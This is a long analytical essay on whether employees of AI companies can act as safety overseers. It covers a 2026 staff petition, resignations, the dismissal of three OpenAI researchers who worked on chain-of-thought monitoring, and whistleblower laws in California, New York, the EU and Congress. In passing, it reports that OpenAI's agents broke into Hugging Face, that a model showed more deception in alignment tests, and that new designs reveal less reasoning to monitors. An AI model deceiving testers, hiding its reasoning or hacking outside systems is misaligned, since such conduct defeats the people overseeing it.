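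Some company leaders joined their staff in supporting the petition. Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it, according to Fortune. At Meta, the chief scientist of the AI laboratory signed, but the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly argued the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was the greater danger, as Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports. Other critics suspected that leading companies wanted regulation to change the rules because they were losing their lead.

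The petition is modest evidence against crowding out. Its signers had the skills to judge the danger themselves, but they still asked for more state-level oversight because they doubted that companies could restrain themselves while competing. The union workers in Weil's study likewise used government inspectors more than other workers did. However, signing a petition is much less risky than complaining about one's own employer, especially when the chief executive has also signed.

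### Jacob Coxon's resignation

OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate the break-in, and METR published its findings in late August. The findings shocked Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on the initial training of models at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI. He resigned on September 8, writing in a post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

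Coxon's claim was narrower than many headlines suggested. He predicted that workplace-level oversight would fail, without exposing a particular failure. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it, but not fake. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process".

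He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. He still held OpenAI shares, and his warning could only have lowered their value. This makes a financial motive unlikely, but it isn't evidence that his prediction is accurate.

Coxon's warning mattered partly because current employees of the AI companies supported it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). (Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend.) Another Anthropic employee told colleagues that Coxon had simply taken their group chat public. A safety researcher at OpenAI said that companies needed to slow down, and a Google DeepMind employee wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone.

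Two days after the resignation, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. According to The Irish Times, it aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Such a group could let engineers complain without one person taking all the risk, as unions do for factory workers. That would require members willing to act on a specific complaint, which is harder than agreeing that AI is dangerous.

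On September 28 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal testing. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had performed poorly on alignment tests and had shown more deception. Here the two levels of oversight complemented each other, because testers found a problem and leaders acted on it without anyone having to resign or write to a newspaper.

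### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

By October 1 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, and Balesni tested whether its models were misaligned. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. Three weeks earlier he had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

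All three had worked on preserving the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Engineers read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Over the summer, researchers had discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar one inside OpenAI.

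On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the site's source. According to a Wall Street Journal account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

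The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. OpenAI's research leaders published a reply the next day. Financial Express quotes the reply in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What is not public |
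|---|---|---|---|
| General grounds | The three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and committed a further breach of trust that their letter left out | They kept to their jobs and to the company's norms at the time | Which policies and information, and what the further breach was |
| The leak about Astra | Investigators suspected Greenblatt, according to Balesni | None of the three was the source, and the article undermined their own work; Greenblatt also denies leaking | Who the source was |
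| Korbak's contact with METR | He used unsanctioned channels; OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation | What he said to METR that broke a rule |
| Balesni's contact with outside groups | He spoke too much to safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt; he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | What OpenAI had authorised him to share |
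| Wang's access to an executive's email | She opened it repeatedly, but the access itself was not a problem | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | What the problem was, if not the access |
| A board-level memo | Its statement does not mention one | Rumours connect them with a memo, but nobody at OpenAI asked them about it | What the memo contained and who shared it |
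| Motive | The decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" | Korbak believes that his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models cost him his job | Any internal record of why OpenAI decided to dismiss them |

Some of what is known about OpenAI's position comes from the researchers' memories of what the company told them. Korbak says he heard one reason, without details, and received nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without describing it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

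The three researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and OpenAI may have been less forgiving because the work was inconvenient. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, which are among its most valuable secrets. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because their contents might have cleared the researchers or proved the company's case. Korbak calls using such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

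The effect on other engineers depends less on OpenAI's motive than on whether they know what the three did wrong. If a company names the act that led to a dismissal, people can avoid it, but otherwise a careful engineer may avoid everything that resembles it, including frank conversations with auditors the company has invited in. Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, specifies that staff may share most information but not model designs.

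Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company. OpenAI says highly critical debates about safety happen there every day and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

The letter also shows how hard it can be to raise concerns beyond management. The researchers addressed it to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, but the company's published reply came from its research leaders. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with outside evaluators, but that has not happened so far. OpenAI later said it had run a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood, although METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

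### David Robinson's departure and the November warnings

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. He had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. He argued that periodic failures are inevitable because OpenAI relies on releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He also argued that the failures grow as models become more capable.

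Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports. He described the problem as cultural and thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply, but a company can stop some releases and still depend on trial and error for the rest. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

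By November, some warnings concerned models that few people outside the companies had seen. Mills reported on November 24 that more than two dozen people had described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to keep the models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

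Two dozen sources are enough to show that these debates took place, but not how many of the companies' thousands of employees shared the fears. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Keeping it internal would also make workplace oversight more important, because customers and outside researchers couldn't find problems the staff had missed.

### Whether staff changed company decisions

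Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the effort. Some employees had that week urged executives to pause, which suggests but does not prove that staff pressure worked.

Company leaders had been growing more open to a slowdown for months. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. On the day the petition appeared, Altman said companies might have to pace development, according to Gold's (2026) *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Two days before Coxon's resignation, Pachocki called for a coordinated slowdown and state intervention, according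 to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

Staff and executives were also reacting to the same incidents, so either group might have changed its position without the other. The resignation more plausibly affected when leaders spoke and how firmly. In July Amodei had signed a request for tools to slow development, and in September he called for a slowdown. Altman also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* leaves open whether Coxon's post caused that delay or prompted Altman to announce one OpenAI had already planned.

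On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no specific security incident or concern had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The announcement came six days after Mills's report, but the report can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October 26 filing, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

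Coxon's resignation and the arguments that followed it came before that filing. Amodei's statement rules out a single incident as the cause, but not months of pressure from staff. Outsiders cannot measure how much Anthropic slowed down because they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches is sceptical of the company's motives but believes it did postpone something, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

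OpenAI's proposed limits have a clearer link to its technical staff. On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Pachocki, who had signed the petition, suggested how to measure this. But as chief scientist he is one of the company's leaders, so his role is little evidence of how much influence ordinary engineers have. The proposal also doesn't commit OpenAI to anything until its rivals agree.

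Project Maven is still better evidence that staff can change a decision. Employees opposed a particular contract, and Google gave it up. Most staff demands in 2026 were for a general slowdown, which their leaders already supported in principle, so it is much harder to tell what effect the staff had.

### Arguments over staff as overseers

Andrias gives the main argument for relying on staff, which is that they can notice risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public. Andrias also argues that society cannot govern AI without listening to them. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, since METR needed help from people like Korbak to understand what had happened inside OpenAI.

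Skilled staff are also hard to replace, and companies compete to hire them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz relays Amodei's account of asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterwards. He is Anthropic's chief executive, and his account flatters the company. Mowshowitz adds that recruits may name a safety practice to fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of why people choose Anthropic. Still, losing a recruit can put pressure on a company whatever her true motives.

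Employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to tolerate risk, and the sums are now large. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing in November. Caution doesn't always reduce a company's value, though. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, but index funds were also buying the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

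Companies' staff are also self-selected, since people who think nobody should build advanced AI are unlikely to apply for a job building it. Coxon said people at Anthropic believe nobody else will behave responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped them justify pushing ahead. The people who speak out are self-selected too, and may be more worried than their colleagues. If Wang's guess is right, about nine-tenths of staff at the leading companies did not sign the petition, possibly because they disagreed with it, were afraid to sign or did not care.

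Leaks are a more serious objection, because they can create the danger the leaker wants to prevent. The public may have learned from the article about Astra that models were becoming harder to monitor, but competitors may also have learned that the technique worked. Pachocki called the reporting confused, and worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody could monitor. The three researchers said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This risk is a good reason to restrict technical details to people who need them, but a weak reason to stop staff from telling a board or a regulator that a danger exists.

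Engineers are not accountable to voters. A few hundred people with rare skills could force a company to refuse work that an elected government wants, as Google's employees did over Project Maven. OpenAI's staff were also not accountable to the public when they helped overturn the board's 2023 decision to fire Sam Altman. Executives don't answer to voters either, but a democratic government has a better claim than engineers or executives to decide what its military may use.

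This objection applies to a staff veto over policy, but much less to giving engineers a voice, because a government can hear a warning and still decide to go ahead. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* largely avoided the problem by asking the government to act instead of trying to impose a slowdown themselves. A narrow power to pause an unsafe test also raises few questions about democracy, because it covers only whether that test continues for now.

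### Leaving or staying

On October 8, the day the dismissed researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. Mishkin had encouraged people who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The dismissed researchers also asked their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

Resigning deprives a company of an employee's skills and frees the employee to speak, particularly if they have not signed an agreement to stay silent. Coxon reached far more people by resigning than he could have from inside Anthropic. But former employees soon know less about unreleased models, and they can no longer object when colleagues are about to run a dangerous test. Later resignations may also attract less attention. Robinson himself wrote that leaving OpenAI in protest had become something of a cliché.

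Resignations can also make the remaining staff less likely to report dangers. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 engineers each have a 50% chance of reporting any danger they see, that the other 80 each have a 2% chance, and that three engineers chosen at random see each danger. At least one of them will report about 31% of dangers. If the 20 leave and the company replaces them with people like the other 80, the figure falls to about 6%. The company might improve its safety practices in response, but it would have to improve them a great deal to make up for the loss.

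Whether to stay or leave depends partly on a person's job. Coxon worked on training more capable models, so his departure removed little safety review and may have slowed Anthropic slightly. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of its ability to find problems, while work on more capable models continues. But if managers routinely ignore her findings, her presence may do more to reassure the public than to reduce the danger.

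Employees who stay at a company to raise concerns are more effective when they can act together. According to Andrias, only 1.3% of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union, compared with 6% across the private sector. Technology workers are well paid and often identify with management. But many chose their careers because they believed that technology would benefit society, and Andrias argues that they may organise when an employer betrays that belief. Google DeepMind's staff in Britain decided to unionise in 2026, partly over concerns about military uses of their work.

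The case for staying at an AI company to press for changes also depends on how companies treat employees who do so. Korbak, Wang and Balesni took this approach at OpenAI. If their former colleagues believe the three lost their jobs for doing so, they will expect less from staying. A clear account of what the researchers did wrong, or an independent finding that OpenAI treated them unfairly, would help those colleagues decide whether to stay.

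## What laws and official agreements require inside AI companies

Whether an engineer can safely report a danger depends partly on where she works, what her job is and whether the danger breaks a law. Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of the most advanced AI. Companies therefore answer to a few states and the European Union, and have made voluntary agreements with the White House. The table shows the status of the main laws and agreements in early December 2026, and whether they shift oversight up to leaders and governments or support oversight by technical staff.

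| Instrument | Status | What it moves upward | What it does for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Incident reports and risk summaries go to the state, and staff reports go to directors | Anonymous channel and protection from retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Incident reports go to the state within 72 hours | Relies on an older state whistleblower law |
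| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with enforcement due from August 2026 | Incident reports go to the European AI Office | Room to challenge risk decisions, and protection from retaliation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Staff reports go to regulators and Congress | Protection for employees and contractors |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Outside verifiers report to the government, which can halt work | Auditors get access to staff |
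| Executive order of June 2026 | Signed, but review is voluntary | The government sees models before release | No reported protection |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Signed, but voluntary | Auditors and a board committee review safety | No reported protection for individuals |

### California's SB 53

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law.

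These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of their models.

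Now that the framework is binding, a company that skips a test promised in it breaks the law. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager, so anyone on the company's staff can safely report the skipped test. A vaguer framework leaves fewer breaches to report, so each company partly decides how much protection its own engineers have. Several have recently weakened their promises. According to LawAI, the reporting deadlines have the useful side effect of giving a company a reason to tell employees when it has reported an incident, because employees who think it concealed one may go to the state.

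SB 53 gives a smaller group the right to report dangers even when no law has been broken. These "covered employees" are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage, and a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death. The definition could be read broadly enough to include anyone working on information security, or so narrowly that it covers only part of the safety team, and the courts may have to decide. The law leaves out contractors, though some who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are employees.

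The danger must also be large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
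- by evading the control of its developer or user

If a model contributed to ten separate incidents that killed 30 people each, the definition would not cover them, despite the total of 300 deaths. It also would not cover a cyberattack that a person directed, whatever its size. The law gives no figure for how likely the harm must be, so an engineer who sees a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths can't be sure that a court would call the risk material.

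Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting these risks and breaches of SB 53. The company must send whoever made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. OpenAI's own policy lets its compliance team decide whether the board hears about a safety concern, and this requirement limits that power.

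A covered employee can sue under SB 53 if her company punishes her for a protected report. Once she shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the company. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. An employee who sincerely suspects a danger but lacks reasonable cause could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if she lost her anonymity and the company dismissed her.

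The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The maximum fine for breaching a safety framework is a hundred times the maximum for retaliating against an engineer who reported the breach. A lawsuit could cost the company more. LawAI expects an employee who wins in court to receive damages. But Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 does not spell out damages or back pay, and expects long disputes over what a court can award.

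### Two employees with the same concern

Suppose Ana and Ben work for a large developer in San Francisco. Ana tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, and Ben builds the billing system. Both see test results showing that a simple trick gets an unreleased model to give expert-level help with making a deadly pathogen. The executives have seen the results too and plan to release the model anyway, which breaks no law.

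| Situation | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the danger itself to California's attorney general | SB 53 protects her | SB 53 probably doesn't protect him |
| Reports that the company skipped a test its framework required | The law protects her | The law protects him |
| Uses the anonymous channel | For the danger or the skipped test | Most likely only for the skipped test |
| Does the same job as a contractor | Probably loses these protections | Probably loses these protections |

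Ben's safest course is to look for a breach. If the company committed in its framework to an outside evaluation that never took place, or claims on its website that the model has no such ability, he can report that and describe the danger as part of the explanation. If he finds no breach, he might still sue for wrongful dismissal under principles that California's judges have developed. Luskin thinks these principles give AI employees significant rights, but even a lawyer can find it hard to predict whether the principles will apply.

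Ben could also ask Ana to make the report. Although two people know about the danger, whether it gets reported would then depend on whether she is willing to risk her job. SB 53 might encourage people like Ben to treat such dangers as the safety team's responsibility. That would be a form of social shirking, but nobody has yet studied whether the law has this effect.

### Arguments over SB 53

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected Ben, as well as contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill and found that amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed protection for most of those people. It also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which let any employee or contractor report any safety hazard. Those older laws, and general whistleblower laws in some other states, already protected reports of unsafe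 practices that may be legal, although Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it the first law he knew of to do so.

The newspaper's strongest criticism, that SB 53 mostly protects people only after somebody has been hurt, seems mistaken. Most items on the law's list of critical safety incidents require actual harm, but that list is used to define which jobs make someone a covered employee. The text that Kodama and Chen quote protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a danger. Ana doesn't have to wait for a death or prove that one will happen. But she does have to judge whether the possible harm exceeds 50 people or $1 billion, and fear of misjudging it could keep her quiet.

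Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defends the narrower version. He argues that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to control where sensitive information goes, but a weaker reason to treat Ana and Ben differently, because the attorney general could keep either report confidential.

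Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, object more fundamentally that the law makes employees do what companies should have to do themselves. A developer must publish a risk assessment, but it doesn't have to tell the state about a specific new danger in a released model until harm occurs. Late amendments also removed protection for outside evaluators, whom a company can silence with a nondisclosure agreement.

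The people who receive a warning may not be able to act on it. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. SB 53 therefore strengthens Ana's ability to raise concerns but gives neither her nor the state a veto. In a survey of AI company staff by AIWI, which Koch founded, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, so the result may reflect only a few people. They report, however, that the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert.

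### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident and must write more detailed frameworks. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law has no 50-person threshold and also covers contractors. It would protect both Ana and Ben if they worked in New York.

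Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and its general whistleblower law is similarly broad. Any employee in the state can report a substantial and specific danger if she believes in good faith that it exists, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. These states' general whistleblower laws would protect Ben better than California's AI-specific law, but most of the engineers who build the leading models work in California.

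### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in setting rules on how companies treat disagreement among their staff. Its code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part on safety, but Meta has not, so it has to show by other means that it obeys the Act. Signatories must let staff communicate openly and challenge decisions about risk. They must also give risk teams enough resources, keep them independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. A company that tied its safety testers' bonuses to release dates would struggle to show that it met the last requirement.

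The code also requires signatories to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which supervises these models, within 2 to 15 days depending on the type of harm. Signatories normally have to use independent outside evaluators for new models, and the code recommends giving those evaluators at least 20 working days with a model before release. An engineer might find it easier to raise a concern with the evaluators than with her manager, provided the company lets her talk to them.

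Signatories also promise not to retaliate against anyone who learns of a systemic risk through work for the company and reports it to the authorities on reasonable grounds. This wording seems broad enough to include contractors, and perhaps Ben. But the promise is part of a code that the European Commission enforces, so it probably wouldn't let him sue in California.

People whose employment contracts fall under EU law have firmer protection. Article 87 of the AI Act links the Act to the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which from August 2026 lets them enforce their rights if an employer retaliates over a report about AI. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool some months earlier, so people could report to it before those protections applied.

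The directive requires whoever investigates a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch argue in their best-practice guide, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), that such deadlines matter because the belief that nothing will happen deters whistleblowers more than anything else. Three months is still slow for AI development. At OpenAI in 2026, less than two months passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the break-in at Hugging Face.

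### Bills before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the country, whatever their role, who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, breaches of federal law or certain dangers to public safety. They could report to managers, regulators or any member of Congress, among others. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. If they won, they would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force them into arbitration.

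AIWI wants Congress to pass the bill but has found several gaps in it. The most serious is that the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger alone. If Ana's company had added a weak filter to the model, it could tell the court that it had responded, and she would have to show that the response was inadequate. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, expect it to take years of litigation to settle what the phrase means, and they recommend deleting it.

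They also object that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not of state law. State law fills this gap for Californian employees, but a contractor who reported that a company had broken SB 53 might have no protection under either the bill or state law, unless the breach also created a serious danger. The bill also leaves out researchers at outside organizations who test a company's models without working for it.

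Much of an AI engineer's pay comes in shares, which could weaken the deterrent effect of awarding double lost pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44–57% of it in shares. If a court counted only the cash, twice a year's lost pay would be between about $480,000 and $620,000. That would roughly replace the engineer's total pay for the year and leave little extra to deter the company. Courts may well count lost shares, but the bill doesn't explicitly include them. It also doesn't protect the visas of foreign engineers, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

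An employer may also argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was only doing her job, not blowing the whistle. California's general whistleblower law rules out this argument, but the federal bill does not address it.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

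The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would mainly strengthen government oversight. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and send its report to the company and the government at the same time, so executives could not soften it first.

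The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 contains no such veto. Verifiers who found such a risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours.

Engineers would benefit mostly through the auditors and verifiers, who could demand access to a company's staff as well as its records. An engineer might find it easier to answer an auditor's question honestly than to start a complaint herself. Members of the public, and presumably engineers, could also report incidents to the government in confidence. But officials would have to review every report from a developer, while they could choose whether to review the others. If they were short of time, they might read a company's account of an incident and miss an engineer's report of it.

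The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft package that would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Frontier safety, now covered by laws in California, New York and Illinois, would become a federal matter, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the draft (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the override reached SB 53's rules on employees, Ana could lose her right to report a danger that broke no law. She and Ben could still report breaches of the new federal rules, because California's general law covers federal offences too. If Congress also passed Grassley's bill, contractors across the country could report those breaches as well, so the order in which Congress passed the bills would matter to engineers.

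In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a hearing in November and thought the whole package might reach a vote in December. President Trump has also acted against state laws directly, ordering federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge those he considered too onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Governors of both parties objected, and Florida's argued that an executive order can't block states.

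The Senate has made less progress. On September 29, Senator Mark Warner sought unanimous consent for a bill proposing an AI Safety Board, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Separate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had also stalled by that day (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

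Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act without first going to court. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from political interference, but the government would depend more on engineers for evidence because it would have to prove its case quickly.

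### Voluntary agreements with the White House

In May 2026 several developers agreed to let a testing centre in the Commerce Department see their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. On June 2 President Trump extended this approach with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President), which asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

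Early access gives the government its own source of information, so it depends less on what executives choose to report. But access a month before release comes late in a model's development. A review of finished models might never have examined the internal testing during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The review is also voluntary, so a company worried about what officials might find could decline.

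The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, deals more directly with how companies organise safety. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
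3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord mostly strengthens oversight by company leaders, though its first two layers would also give some technical staff a formal role. The second layer resembles the internal audit that most companies' frameworks lacked in 2025. As reported, however, the accord offers no anonymous channel, no protection from retaliation and no right to stop work. If an executive dismissed an engineer's warning, the board committee would hear of it only if an auditor or one of the internal teams passed it on.

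Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Amodei, who signed it, described it as only "a start". On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Trade secrets and classified information

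An engineer whom the law protects from dismissal may still not be free to reveal what she knows. A trade secret is information that is valuable partly because a company keeps it secret, such as the design of a new model. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ana's warning concerns a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 forbids her employer to dismiss her for reporting it, but the federal law might not protect her from a trade-secret claim if she included details of the model's design. Grassley's bill could leave a similar doubt, because it protects only a "lawful act".

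Lawmakers have good reasons to limit which disclosures the law protects. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets simply by hiring one of its engineers. Publishing exactly how a model helps to make a weapon could also help someone make one. These are weaker reasons to restrict confidential reports to officials than to restrict leaks to the press.

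Classification would restrict engineers more severely, because revealing classified information to people without clearance can be a crime. The June order already provides for classified tests of AI models. If the government classified the results of Ana's tests, she could no longer show them to California's attorney general, an outside evaluator or Ben unless they had the right clearance. She could still tell a cleared federal official, but in a government-run project that official might work for the people whose decision she was questioning. SB 53 would help her even less in such a project, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Luskin notes that the atomic bomb tests in Nevada were also lawful, and that people still suffer from their effects.

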